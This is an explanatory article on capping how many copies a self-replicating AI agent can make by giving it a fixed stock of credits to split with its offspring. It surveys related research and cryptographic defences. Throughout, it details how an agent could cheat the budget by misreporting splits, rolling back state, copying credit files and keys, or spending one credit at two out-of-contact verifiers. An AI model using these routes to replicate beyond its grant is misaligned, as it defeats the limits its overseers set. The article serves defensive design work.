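# Forging and double-spending replication credits carried by the agent that replicates

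## How a split replication budget works and three ways to falsify it

An AI agent must spend one replication credit to create each copy of itself. An agent here is a program built around an AI model that carries out tasks on its own by running commands, calling other software and, in some systems, starting other agents. In a split replication budget, the first agent starts with a fixed stock of credits and must share what is left with every copy it makes, and each copy must do the same with its own copies. The initial stock, chosen before any copy exists, therefore sets a maximum size for the whole family.

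A split replication budget would need little else to work if every program were honest. But the agent carrying the credits may gain from having more of them, and an agent that can copy its own program can usually copy and edit the file that stores its balance.

The scheme involves an issuer, a holder and a verifier. The issuer, such as the company that launches the first agent, is entitled to create credits. The holder is the agent that carries credits and may try to cheat. The verifier checks a credit and can refuse to let a copy run without one, so the natural candidate is whoever controls the computers on which copies would start. One organisation may be both issuer and verifier, but the verifier may also be a stranger in another country who has no evidence except the credit itself.

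Many of the defences rely on digital signatures and cryptographic hashes. A digital signature is a string the issuer computes from a message with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Without the secret key, nobody has a practical way to produce a valid signature on a message the issuer never signed. A hash is a short fingerprint that a public procedure computes from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody has a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

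A gatekeeper who refuses most requests to replicate cannot replace a fixed total. *Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) models replication as a branching process, which is also used to model whether an epidemic dies out. Each agent tries to start b others and the gatekeeper approves each attempt with probability p, so an agent has bp children on average. The population dies out if bp is at most 1, but may grow without limit if bp is higher, no matter how many requests the gatekeeper has refused. In simulations with eight attempts per agent, no population reached 100,000 agents when bp was 0.9, but 21% did when it was 1.1.

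A cap of 4,096 total activations contained even a population averaging two children per agent, which escaped 90% of the time without the cap. This follows from arithmetic, since 4,096 activations cannot produce 100,000 agents. The advantage of capping the total is that the limit holds for any value of b. Takashita does not say how a growing population would share the cap, but one option is to split it.

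### The splitting rule

Each birth uses up one credit, and parent and child divide the rest between them in whole credits, in any proportion. An agent with no credits may go on working but may not replicate. The rule keeps one sum constant, which makes that sum an invariant:

credits held by all agents + births so far = first grant

Each birth uses one credit, so the number of unused credits plus the number of births always equals the first grant. Splitting the remaining credits between agents doesn't change this sum. Since no balance can fall below zero, the number of births can never exceed the first grant.

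Take a grant of 8 credits to an agent A. One possible history runs as follows.

| Event | Balances afterwards | Credits held | Births so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A 8 | 8 | 0 |
| A creates B | A 4, B 3 | 7 | 1 |
| A creates C | A 2, B 3, C 1 | 6 | 2 |
| B creates D | A 2, B 1, C 1, D 1 | 5 | 3 |
| A creates E | A 1, B 1, C 1, D 1, E 0 | 4 | 4 |
| A, B, C and D create one child each | all 0 | 0 | 8 |

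The lineage ends with 8 births and 9 agents, counting A. Dividing the budget differently changes the shape of the family tree but not its size. If A gives its children no credits, it has eight childless children. If each parent passes all its remaining credits to its child, the lineage is a chain of eight single descendants. The lineage stays smaller only if some agents leave credits unspent.

When an agent is permanently switched off, its unspent credits can either lapse or return to its parent. If they lapse, the invariant holds as long as the agent's balance stays in the count. The credit spent to create the agent is not refunded. With refunds, the budget would limit how many agents can run at once instead of how many are ever created, and agents would be rewarded for reporting shutdowns that never happened.

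A parent and child can divide the budget on their own, without knowing how many relatives they have or what those relatives hold, and the limit on the whole lineage still applies. The scheme therefore works offline (without contact with the issuer or a shared record at the moment of use), as long as both agents do the subtraction.

With a per-copy counter, each child inherits its parent's full limit, less one, instead of a share of a common stock. When an agent with a counter of 8 creates a child, both then have 7. If N(n) is the largest population that can grow from one agent with a counter of n, then N(n) = 2 × N(n − 1), with N(0) = 1. A counter of 8 therefore allows 2^8 = 256 agents, while a split budget of 8 allows 9. For 20, the figures are 1,048,576 and 21. Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, proposes such a counter, modelled on telomeres (the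 chromosome ends that shorten as cells divide), for machines that would build copies of themselves on the Moon.

Software that lets AI agents start other agents often limits depth, which is a looser constraint than a split budget. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) sets a default depth of 3, and *AgentSpawn* (2026) proposes three levels: parent, child and grandchild. A depth limit reduces the child's allowance but not the parent's, so by itself it does not cap the number of children or the total number of descendants. Ten children per agent over three generations already makes 1,110 descendants. A depth limit may still be good enough for stopping runaway recursion in a coding task.

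### Misreporting, duplication and minting

Misreporting means stating a false balance, split, birth or death. In the first birth in the table, A uses one credit, leaving 7, then gives 3 to B and should keep 4. If A keeps 7 instead, the two agents hold 10 credits. Adding the one birth so far gives 11, but under the invariant the total should equal the grant of 8. Even if every agent is honest from then on, the lineage ends with 12 agents instead of 9. B has done nothing wrong and can't tell that A misreported, because it knows only that it received 3 credits.

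A could also have hidden the birth and kept claiming 8 credits. If a dead agent's credits return to its parent, A could falsely report B dead and take back B's 3 credits while B keeps running with the same 3.

Duplication means making an exact copy of a valid credit. This applies only if the credit is an object, such as a file signed by the issuer, and not just a number in the agent's memory. Copying a credit does not itself create an agent. The harm comes from double-spending, which is getting the same credit accepted more than once. Nobody can realistically stop a program from copying a file on a machine it controls, so defences try to stop a credit from being accepted more than once.

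Minting means creating credit that the issuer never granted, and it is forgery in the strict sense. The agent might fake the issuer's signature, steal the secret key, or add an entry to whatever record the verifier checks.

These labels overlap when the balance is just a number that the agent keeps for itself. If A writes 7 where it should have written 4, that can be described as either misreporting a split or minting 3 credits. The labels are distinct once credits are signed objects, because a good signature scheme makes minting very hard but does nothing to prevent duplication.

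Suppose a parent never subtracts the credits it gives its child, so that both hold all 7 remaining credits after the first birth, and every later pair does the same. If every agent replicates once per round, the lineage's total goes from 8 credits to 14, 24, 40, 64, 96, 128, 128 and, after the eighth round, 0. By then there are 256 agents, instead of the 9 that a correctly split budget allows. The split budget has become a per-copy counter, because "both keep the remainder" and "both inherit the count less one" are the same instruction.

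Even the limit of 256 holds only if every agent still spends credits on its own births. An agent that also restores its state from before the spending (a rollback) has its 8 credits again after each child. The budget then sets no bound, and the agent can keep replicating for as long as it finds somewhere to run the children.

### Copying the agent copies the wallet

An agent that replicates can duplicate its credits without a separate act of forgery. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a report that includes tests of self-replication, defines it as an agent's deployment of a complete working replica on other machines without human supervision. The replica includes the model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the application code and the runtime environment. If the credits are files in that environment, a faithful copy of the agent includes them too.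 A person, by contrast, has to forge a banknote to spend it twice, because having a child does not copy the parent's money.

The permitted act and the fraud are thus nearly the same operation, except that after an honest first birth somebody has to delete 3 credits from A's wallet and 4 from B's. The fraud can therefore also happen by accident, for instance when a machine crashes after the copying and before the deletion. A verifier who later sees the surplus credits may have no way to tell whether they came from a crash or from deliberate fraud.

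Replication copies secret keys along with the agent's other files. If A signs its requests with a stored key, B has that key too, and a verifier can't tell the two apart by their signatures. A hash of the agent's files doesn't help, since identical files have identical hashes. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) makes a similar point about agents that rewrite their own code. The same program can be installed twice, or restored after someone revokes its permissions, so its fingerprint identifies the program but not a particular period in which it was authorised to run. The paper's scheme therefore gives each new generation a fresh sequence number from outside the agent.

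Two better-known attacks resemble double-spending but need different defences. One is the Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many, usually to collect more than its share of votes or free allowances. False identities don't help against a split budget, because a new identity starts with no credits. They would help only if the issuer granted credits to every newcomer that asked.

In a replay attack, somebody resends an old message, often somebody else's. An eavesdropper who has recorded a valid order to create one copy could send it again and get a second copy. A verifier can prevent this by keeping a list of past orders and rejecting exact repeats. That list can miss a double-spend, in which the rightful holder uses one credit for two different new orders, one for child B and one for child C, so the verifier also has to track the credits.

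### Earlier uses of splitting

The technique of conserving a total by splitting it is about forty years old and comes from memory management. Garbage collection frees memory cells that a running program no longer uses. One method stores in each cell a count of the pointers that lead to it and frees the cell when the count reaches zero. On a machine with several processors, one processor might copy a cell's only pointer and send a message to raise the count, then destroy the copy and send a message to lower it. If the second message arrives first, the count reaches zero and the system frees a cell that is still in use.

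Bevan (1987), in *Distributed garbage collection using reference counting*, and, independently, Paul Watson and Ian Watson avoided the problem with weighted reference counting, which gives each pointer a weight. The patent application *Garbage collection in a computer system* (Watson, 1987) gives an example. A new cell has a count of 128, and its only pointer has a weight of 128. Copying the pointer leaves two pointers of weight 64, and the count stays at 128. Destroying one of them subtracts 64 from the count. The weights always add up to the count, and since the count only falls, the order in which messages arrive no longer matters. Bevan's scheme sends a message between machines only when a pointer disappears, so a pointer can be copied without sending one, just as an agent can divide its credits offline.

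The analogy breaks down when little weight is left. Copying a pointer splits its weight without using any up, whereas a birth costs a credit. When a weight has shrunk to 1 and cannot be halved, Watson's system inserts a dummy cell with a new count of 128 between the pointer and its target, then carries on splitting. That repair is sensible for memory, where running out of weight is a nuisance, but a replication budget is meant to run out, so the same repair would mint new credits.

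The same arithmetic was soon used to detect when a computation spread over many processes has finished. This is hard because a process that looks idle may be about to receive a message that sets it working again. Friedemann Mattern and Shing-Tsaan Huang each published a solution in 1989, and *A taxonomy of distributed termination detection algorithms* (Matocha and Camp, 1998) traces their approach back to garbage collection. *Revisiting Credit Distribution Algorithms for Distributed Termination Detection* (Bosilca, Bouteiller and colleagues, 2021) describes a controlling process that hands out a fixed total of credit. A process that sends a message attaches part of its credit to the message and keeps the rest, and a process that falls idle returns all its credit to the controller. When the controller has the full total again, no process is working and no message is in transit.

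These algorithms were not designed to withstand cheating. Bosilca and colleagues assume reliable processes and a reliable network. Matocha and Camp looked specifically for algorithms that tolerate Byzantine failures, in which processes may send each other false information, and found that none had yet been proposed. A process that returned more credit than it held could make the controller announce the end while others were still busy. The invariant carries over to replicating agents, but in these systems it depended on the assumption that processes were honest, which is a poor assumption to make about an agent with a reason to replicate.

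### Whether AI agents have such a budget

As of December 2026 there seems to be no published scheme that gives an AI agent a fixed number of births to divide with its offspring. Whether some company uses one internally is harder to know. Several recent proposals divide something else:

- *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (2026) conserves a probability of causing harm, which an agent shares with the agents it starts.
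- *L3M* (2026), a runtime for agents that extend themselves, makes the right to start others a permission with three levels. A parent lends each child "fuel" out of what it has left, the system refuses an overdraft, and the loan goes back to the parent when the child retires.
- In *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026), a server that rents a machine for its offspring passes on 40% of the Bitcoin that remains after it has paid the costs. What it splits is money, and more money can arrive from outside.
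- *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) has the phrase "replication budget", but means the savings that an agent needs before it can afford a copy.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) uses registration. A component called a legal interlock relays a replicating agent's regulated transactions, but does not relay any for an unregistered copy.

Zhu and Wang come closest. Their opening example is the error of the two sevens in another currency. An agent may spend 100 units and occupy one slot for running. It produces two modified successors, a rule that looks at each successor separately lets both inherit the whole grant, and the pair can now spend 200 units in two slots. Their remedy is a ledger, a record of who owns what that the agents cannot rewrite. When an agent forks, a single transaction on the ledger retires it and activates its children, whose allocations together may not exceed what the parent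 had left. For each original grant, the amount spent so far plus the balances of all active descendants must stay within the grant. (The same pair extend budget-splitting to lost messages and crashes in Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, where the budget covers things like payments and paid calls to other software.)

That inequality is nearly the invariant of a split replication budget, with spending in place of births. Zhu and Wang's scheme deducts units for protected effects such as payments, but not for a fork itself. Adding "start one more agent" to the effects that use up the budget, with a deduction of one unit, would presumably turn the scheme into a split replication budget, though to keep running, a parent would have to appear as one of its own children.

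Their ledger can stop an unauthorised copy from producing protected effects, but not from running. Even this requires complete mediation, which means that every route to the controlled act passes through the verifier. The proofs do not cover forgery, because they assume that agents cannot fake the ledger's records. The prototype does not authenticate its callers or check public-key signatures.

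## What a signed credit proves, and why a copy of it passes the same check

A valid signature shows that the issuer created a credit, but not whether the holder has already used it. In *The Digital Euro and Its Token-Based Offline Modality*, an expert opinion for the European Data Protection Board, Jager (2025) defines unforgeability for digital money as the inability to create new tokens. Jager does not count cloning a token as forgery, and treats resistance to double-spending as a separate requirement.

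Protection against forgery and protection against double-spending are easy to confuse because banknotes provide both. A banknote is hard to counterfeit, and a person who hands it over no longer has it. A signed file is at least as hard to forge, but the sender still has it after sending it.

### A signed credit

Suppose the issuer gives agent A its whole grant of 8 credits in one signed file.

| Field | Content | Purpose |
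|---|---|---|
| Serial number | 5031 | Distinguishes this file from every other grant |
| Value | 8 | The number of births it allows |
| Owner key | A's public key | Identifies who may spend it |
| Issuer's signature | Computed from the three fields above | Shows that the issuer approved exactly these contents |

A verifier first checks the issuer's signature against the issuer's public key. It then sends A a fresh random number, and A signs that number together with its order to start a copy. Only someone with A's secret key can do this, so a thief who steals only the file cannot spend it.

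The signature prevents minting, because it no longer matches if A changes the 8 to 80 or invents a serial number. It only partly prevents misreporting. A cannot overstate what the issuer granted, but the issuer signed the file before A had any children, so the signature does not cover later births and splits. After the first birth in the earlier example, A should have 4 credits left, but it still has a validly signed file worth 8. The signature does not prevent duplication, because a copy of the file has the same bytes and the same signature. A copy of the whole agent, including its secret key, can also answer the random-number challenge.

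To give credits to its child B, A can sign a transfer to B's public key. B then presents the issuer's signature on the grant and A's signature on the transfer. Jager calls this transferability and thinks a digital currency might do without it by having phones show money received from other people as a separate balance that the owner can only deposit at a bank. That workaround suits a replication budget badly, because a child that had to contact the issuer before using its share could not replicate offline.

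The issuer could also sign eight files worth one credit each. A parent would then split its budget by handing over files, which leaves no arithmetic to falsify, but a dishonest parent could keep copies of the files it gives away.

### Two verifiers and one credit

Take a single file worth one birth. The case against relying on signatures alone has four premises:

1. The credit and the keys needed to spend it are ordinary data.
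2. The holder can copy its data.
3. Two verifiers are out of contact with each other and with any shared record.
4. Each verifier must accept an honest holder with an unspent credit.

It follows that both verifiers, say one in Oslo and one in Santiago, accept the same credit. If A is honest and goes only to Oslo, the operators there have to accept it. If A is dishonest and goes to both, the Oslo operators still receive the same file, a correctly signed order and no message from Santiago. They can't tell this from the honest case, so they accept. The same holds in Santiago. A more sophisticated credit format doesn't help, because A can show Santiago anything it can show Oslo.

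Reuse of a credit is limited only if each verifier keeps a list of the serial numbers it has accepted. Each credit can then start at most one copy of the agent per verifier, so k isolated verifiers allow at most k times the original grant. With 8 credits and 50 isolated data centres, that is at most 400 copies.

Jager relates offline money to the CAP theorem, a result about systems spread over several machines. When a broken connection divides such a system, it cannot both keep its records consistent and answer every request. Jager concludes that designers have to add something to the cryptography, such as secure hardware, or relax the requirement to work offline.

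Each premise can be challenged. A designer could demand something besides data, such as evidence that the agent is physically at the Oslo site. Proximity is hard to establish over a data connection, though, because, as Jager points out, a byte looks the same whether it has travelled two centimetres or crossed an ocean. Evidence that the agent is running on one particular machine usually comes from a secret key inside that machine, in which case the evidence is reliable only if the agent cannot copy the key.

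Encrypting the credit does not stop copying, since the holder can copy the encrypted file too. Programming languages offer a partial remedy. In Zhu and Wang's *Token Budgets*, a budget is an object that Rust does not allow a program to clone or to use after giving it away. This protects against careless code, but not against an agent that can edit its own memory or run a program that the Rust compiler has not checked. Secure chips are meant to enforce the same rule on a hostile holder.

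A short gap in contact between the verifiers is enough. If Oslo and Santiago compare their lists once an hour, A has up to an hour to spend the same credit at both, and software can send two requests at the same moment. A shared record removes the gap only if both verifiers consult it before they start the copy.

The remaining option is to relax the requirement that verifiers always accept an honest holder, and have them accept at random. If each of k isolated verifiers accepts with probability 1/k, a cheat that presents the same credit to all of them gets one replication on average, but can still get more than the credit allows by chance. An honest agent that can reach only one verifier fails most of the time.

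A better option is to name one verifier in each credit. Of 8 credits, 5 might be valid only in Oslo and 3 only in Santiago. Each site keeps its own list and refuses credits meant for the other, so the lineage stays within 8 births even though the two sites never communicate. Zhu and Wang prove more generally that several isolated branches can all spend without risk of overspending only if each unit is assigned to one branch in advance.

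An agent stranded near Santiago with credits for Oslo cannot replicate, even if it is honest, and moving a credit between the sites requires contact. It also matters who receives the allocation. In Zhu and Wang's system, a trusted store in each branch moves the budget, and the untrusted agent can only make proposals. Reserving credits for agent A instead of for Oslo would not prevent double-spending, because A could still copy them.

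A designer may also accept the conclusion and settle for identifying the cheat at reconciliation.

### Proving that a split adds up

A verifier who sees all the numbers can add them up to catch a false split, such as A's claim to have 7 credits left instead of 4. If the lineage's owner wants to keep the balances private, A can prove the split is correct without revealing them.

The usual tool is a commitment, which works like a number in a sealed envelope. A fixes the number now, nobody else can read it, and A cannot later open the envelope to show a different one. A Pedersen commitment to the number a has the form

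C(a) = g^a × h^r

where g and h are public elements of a suitable mathematical group and r is a random number that hides a. A must not know which power of g gives h, since with that knowledge it could open the envelope to any number it liked. Finding that power is a discrete logarithm problem, which is thought to be very hard in well-chosen groups.

Multiplying two commitments adds the exponents. Leaving out the random numbers, which add in the same way,

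C(a) · C(b) = C(a + b)

For the first birth, A publishes commitments to its own remaining share and to B's. The verifier multiplies them by a commitment to the 1 credit used and compares the product with the commitment to the original 8. An honest split, with 4 credits for A and 3 for B, passes because 1 + 4 + 3 = 8. If A commits to 7 for itself, the product is a commitment to 11, and the verifier rejects the split.

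Negative numbers would defeat this check. A could commit to 12 for itself and −5 for B, and 1 + 12 − 5 is also 8. A could then use the 12 and discard the −5. A range proof prevents this by showing that a committed number lies between fixed limits, without revealing the number.

One way to build a range proof is to write the number in binary. For a share v between 0 and 15, A commits separately to four digits and proves that each is either 0 or 1, without showing which. The verifier then checks that

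C(v) = C(b₀) · C(b₁)² · C(b₂)⁴ · C(b₃)⁸

Four binary digits cannot add up to −5. In these groups, −5 is the same as a very large positive number, which would take far more than four digits to write. Newer methods such as Bulletproofs, from 2018, make the proofs much shorter.

A can still split the same credit twice. It can sign one split for child B and present it in Oslo, then sign another for child C and present it in Santiago. Each split uses 1 credit for the birth, leaves 4 for A and gives 3 to the child, so every share is in range and each sum is correct. But together the splits account for 16 credits, twice the grant: 2 for the births, 3 each for B and C, and two certificates worth 4 each for A.

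Each proof checks only one split, and neither shows whether the other exists. The proofs expose false numbers, so A can cheat only by signing the same grant twice. This is some progress, because two conflicting signatures on serial number 5031 are evidence against A if anyone ever compares them.

### Permissions that only narrow

Developers of AI agents already have signed tokens that an agent can pass on in weaker form. A coordinator with access to ten tools might give a helper access to two of them for an hour. Zhu and Wang discuss two such designs. Attenuating Authorization Tokens let a holder derive a new token without contacting the issuer, as long as the new token's tools, arguments, depth and lifetime don't exceed those of the holder's own token. AIP, a protocol for agents' identities and permissions, also passes down a spending ceiling in dollars. The ceiling applies to each token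 separately, so the software running the agents has to add up what they spend.

These tokens are good at preventing an agent from giving away more than it has. But suppose A has one credit left and gives both B and C a token for "at most one birth". Neither child has more than A had, so both tokens are valid, and nothing in them determines which child owns the last unit. If A had a and gave its children b and c, narrowing requires

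b ≤ a and c ≤ a

whereas a split budget requires

b + c ≤ a

If the allowance also falls by one with each generation, the result is a per-copy counter.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) presents a security model for AI agents that delegate work. It defines an agent's permissions as the overlap between its parent's permissions and those of its own role. The overlap of a set with itself is the same set, so a parent can give identical permissions to any number of children without losing any of its own. This works for permission to read a folder, which agents can share, but not for a credit that only one of them may use.

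Muruaga handles budgets separately, capping six quantities, including delegation depth and computing cost. Infrastructure outside the model keeps the running totals and updates them before each action. Muruaga also proves that no agent's reach exceeds its parent's, but this result covers only one line of descent. Keeping two siblings within a shared total would still require a count that covers both, which two isolated verifiers don't have.

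### Quantum tokens

Quantum physics allows a credit that the holder can store but cannot copy, which contradicts the second premise. By the no-cloning theorem, no physical process can turn one unknown quantum state into two copies of it. Around 1970, Stephen Wiesner had the idea of using such states as money. In his scheme, a banknote has a serial number and a string of particles. The bank puts each particle in one of four states at random and keeps its choices secret. A counterfeiter who measures a particle in the wrong way disturbs it. The best possible attack on a single note produces two that the bank would accept with probability (3/4)^n for n particles, or about 3 in 10 trillion for 100 particles.

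A holder of one such credit could give it to Oslo or to Santiago but not to both. But Wiesner's verifiers need the bank's secret list to check a note, and anyone with the list can make more notes. Later schemes aim to let anyone check a note without also letting them make one.

One-shot signatures, which Ryan Amos and colleagues introduced in 2020, would fit a replication budget better. The signing key is a quantum state and signing a message uses it up, but the signature is ordinary data that anyone can check and send over the internet. Agent A could sign one split of its grant, but would then have no key to sign another. Copying the agent's files would not copy the key. The order to start a child would have to name Oslo or Santiago, since A could otherwise send the same signed order to both. A could still choose the site at the last moment, which it couldn't do with a credit reserved in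 advance.

These signatures are still theoretical. Omri Shmueli and Mark Zhandry gave a construction in 2025. Its security depends on the hardness of a lattice problem and on indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that its code reveals almost nothing about how it works. Known methods of obfuscation are far too slow for practical use.

Experiments have concentrated on simpler tokens. Peter Schiansky and colleagues demonstrated payments with quantum light over an optical fibre in Vienna in 2023. The customer measured the light on arrival in a way that tied the payment to one merchant, so nobody had to store a quantum state. Hadriel Mamann and colleagues did store quantum states in a cloud of cold atoms before checking them, but only for microseconds. A replicating agent might need to keep its credits for months. It would also need quantum equipment wherever it ran, so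 it could not take the credits to an ordinary rented server.

### When the holder is a strong AI

An agent that can spend one credit twice has little need to forge the issuer's signature. Forgery would gain it more, however, because it could write itself a grant of any size, while a duplicated credit allows at most one birth per isolated verifier.

Nobody has proved that forging is hard for any signature scheme in use. Cryptographers trust a scheme because capable people have tried to break it and failed, and that record is less reassuring if the holder may be better at mathematics than those people. Muruaga's threat model rules out forgery by assumption, as do most security proofs for systems of this kind.

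In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using the company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, meaning one designed to withstand quantum computers. According to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on Matthew Green's cryptography blog, the attack takes a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK, recovers keys and signs messages of the attacker's choice. If credits were signed with that version, an attacker could use this to forge new ones. HAWK is not in general use, and no production system was affected.

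#### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The October 2026 refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is less alarming for signatures than it looks. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting n true-or-false variables to satisfy a list of conditions with at most three variables each. Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* that the hypothesis is about worst-case time, which was supposed to grow exponentially. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on October 16 without human input, and the result has a computer-checked proof. OpenAI independently reached a similar result.

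Forging a signature can be written as a 3-SAT problem, because it means finding a string that passes the verifier's check. But the formula needs variables for the intermediate steps of that check as well as for the bits of the signature. Suppose, for illustration, that the formula has 100,000 variables and that the new algorithm needs 2^(n/log₂ n) steps for n variables, which would be about 2^6,000 steps. The best general attack that was publicly known on a common 256-bit elliptic-curve key takes about 2^128 steps, which is already out of reach.

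Signatures also never relied on the hypothesis for their security. It concerned the hardest formulas, while a signature scheme has to be secure for keys chosen at random. Mathematicians know how to factor large numbers in less than exponential time, but RSA, one of the oldest schemes, has survived for decades because its users chose longer keys. Whether P equals NP, which would matter much more, is still unknown. Russell Impagliazzo, who proposed the hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi, told AFP that almost nobody would notice any immediate consequences (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard).

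So the refutation does not make any deployed signature forgeable, though it weakens the argument that a problem must be hard because experts have failed to solve it for 25 years.

#### The December 2026 statement

The joint statement that Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued on December 5 bears more directly on deployed systems. While testing unreleased models, researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not extend to the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute. They do not name an algorithm, publish their methods or report forging a signature.

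The companies recommend moving to post-quantum standards based on different mathematics, so the affected schemes are probably older public-key ones, a group that includes RSA and elliptic-curve signatures. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, by thezvi, reports in its timeline that on December 3 Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. These reports don't establish that anyone can forge an elliptic-curve signature today, but they are a good reason not to issue long-lived credits that depend on one.

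Pedersen commitments call for the same caution because they usually rely on elliptic curves too. An agent that could compute the discrete logarithm between the generators g and h could open its commitment to 8 credits as a commitment to 800. The sums and range proofs would still pass, and nobody would see the extra credits because the balances are hidden.

The main replacement for older signatures is ML-DSA, a NIST standard based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On November 30, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-DSA. This work is unrelated to the weaknesses in the joint statement. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that a panel of 21 independent cryptographers found that, at the sizes used in practice, the attack would need far more computing power than the best earlier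 attacks, which are themselves impractical. Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that weakening a hardness assumption does not necessarily break a standardised scheme.

An issuer worried that lattice-based signatures could be broken could use signatures built only from hash functions. Eli Ben-Sasson, whose company builds hash-based proof systems, argues in Blockworks' *Can blockchains save the internet?* that hash functions have no structure, which would leave a mathematician less to exploit. The issuer could also sign every credit with both a lattice-based and a hash-based scheme, and tell verifiers to require both signatures. A forger would then have to break two unrelated schemes.

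Verifiers also need a way to change signature schemes. On December 2, the US National Security Agency told operators of national security systems to prioritize quantum-resistant signatures for firmware and for hardware that they may be unable to update after purchase, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. Replication credits pose a similar problem. If someone breaks the issuer's scheme, the issuer can withdraw it and sign new credits, but an offline verifier will keep accepting forged credits until it learns of the withdrawal.

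## Identifying a double-spender after the fact

Two verifiers who are out of contact will both accept a copied credit, because the copy passes every check that the original passes. They can still collect evidence that identifies the cheat once they compare records. Cryptographers worked out how to do this for digital cash, where a shop wants to accept a coin without contacting the bank and customers want to pay anonymously.

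*Untraceable Electronic Cash* (Chaum, Fiat and Naor, 1990) describes a scheme, presented at a conference in 1988, that keeps customers anonymous even to the bank unless they spend a coin twice, which reveals their account number. A bank can sue a credit card customer who overspends, or blacklist the card, because the card identifies its owner. An anonymous file doesn't, so the bank has neither option unless double-spending reveals who the customer is.

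### Two points on a line

The easiest version to follow uses a straight line. The holder has an identity number, id, and each coin has its own secret random number, r. When the holder spends the coin, the verifier picks a random number c, called the challenge, and the holder must answer with

y = id + r·c mod p

where p is a prime number and "mod p" means the remainder after dividing by p. On a graph, r is the slope of the line and id is the height at which it crosses the vertical axis. Each use of the coin discloses one point. Many lines pass through one point, but only one passes through two.

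With p = 101, id = 42 and slope r = 17, the holder answers Oslo's challenge of 3 with 42 + 3 × 17 = 93. Oslo learns nothing about the holder's identity from this answer, because every identity from 0 to 100 fits it with some slope. Identity 60 with slope 11, for example, also gives 93. If the holder spends the same coin in Santiago and gets the challenge 5, the answer is 42 + 5 × 17 = 127, which is 26 modulo 101.

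Anyone who has both records can now identify the holder. The answers differ by 26 − 93 = −67, which is 34 modulo 101, and the challenges differ by 2. The slope is therefore 34 / 2 = 17, and the identity is 93 − 3 × 17 = 42.

To prevent the holder from making up an answer, the issuer signs id and r in hidden form, and the holder gives a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the answer fits the signed numbers without revealing them.

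The two challenges must also differ. If Santiago sent 3 as well, the records would contain the same point twice. With a realistic p of 256 bits this will not happen by chance, but a dishonest verifier could do it on purpose. Chaum and colleagues considered a customer who tells a friendly second shopkeeper what happened at the first shop. Both shops send the bank the same record, and the bank knows that one shop is lying but not which one. They proposed giving every shop its own fixed challenge, different from every other shop's in many places. For replication credits, the challenge could include the verifier's name.

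The original scheme used pairs of numbers instead of a line. The customer splits the account number many times into two random-looking halves, so that recovering it takes both halves of a pair. The shop sends a random string of bits, and each bit determines which half of one pair the customer opens. If the customer double-spends, the second shop's string will almost certainly differ in at least one bit, and the bank gets both halves of the corresponding pair. With 20 pairs, two random strings match about once in a million times. To check that the customer built the pairs honestly, the bank asks for twice as many as it needs, inspects a random half of them and signs the rest unseen.

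If an issuer of replication credits doesn't care about anonymity, two conflicting ordinary signatures for one credit are enough evidence. The line is worth using only if honest lineages have a claim to privacy, for instance because a company doesn't want data centres to learn which of its agents are replicating.

### Dividing a grant

A parent has to give part of its grant to each child, so it needs a coin it can divide. *Universal Electronic Cash* (Okamoto and Ohta, 1992) arranges the coin as a binary tree. For a grant of 8 credits, the root is worth 8, the two nodes below it are worth 4 each, and so on down to eight leaves worth 1 each. The holder may spend any node once, but may not then spend any node above or below it on the same path.

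The first birth in the earlier example fits this tree. A uses one leaf for the birth, gives B another leaf and a node worth 2, and keeps the other half of the tree, worth 4. If A later gave that whole half to a child and also spent a leaf inside it, the overlap would reveal A's identity.

Okamoto and Ohta do this with square roots. A large number N hides the holder's identity, and only the holder knows N's two prime factors. Modulo N, a square usually has four roots, and certain pairs of roots reveal the factors. With N = 21, both 2 and 5 have the square 4, because 25 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 21, and their difference of 3 is a factor of 21. Spending a node discloses one root. Spending a node below it discloses a number from which anyone can calculate a second root of the same square. The two roots form one of the pairs that reveal the factors of N, and thus the holder's identity.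 If the holder spends the same node twice, random challenges have the same effect.

A tree that divides $1,000 into cents has 17 levels, and Okamoto and Ohta estimate that an average purchase transmits about 20 kilobytes. Each payment takes more work as the tree gets deeper. Pointcheval, Sanders and Traoré (2015) eliminated the tree in *Cut Down the Tree to Achieve Constant Complexity in Divisible E-Cash*. A grant of 8 credits needs only four levels, so the older method would probably be adequate.

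### An allowance for each period

*How to Win the Clone Wars* (Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues, 2006) describes a scheme that lets a holder authenticate anonymously up to n times per period. Its examples include car sensors that should report on the roads without revealing whose car they are in, and game licences that a million players should not be able to share.

The holder gets a "dispenser" containing a secret seed and its own secret key. From the seed it calculates n serial numbers for each period, and it proves to the verifier that the one it is showing belongs to that set. A holder who shows n + 1 tokens in one period has to repeat a serial number. Each token also comes with a tag

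E = pk · f^R

where pk is the holder's public key, f is a secret value fixed for that token and R is the verifier's challenge. This is the same line written in exponents, so two tags with the same serial number reveal pk.

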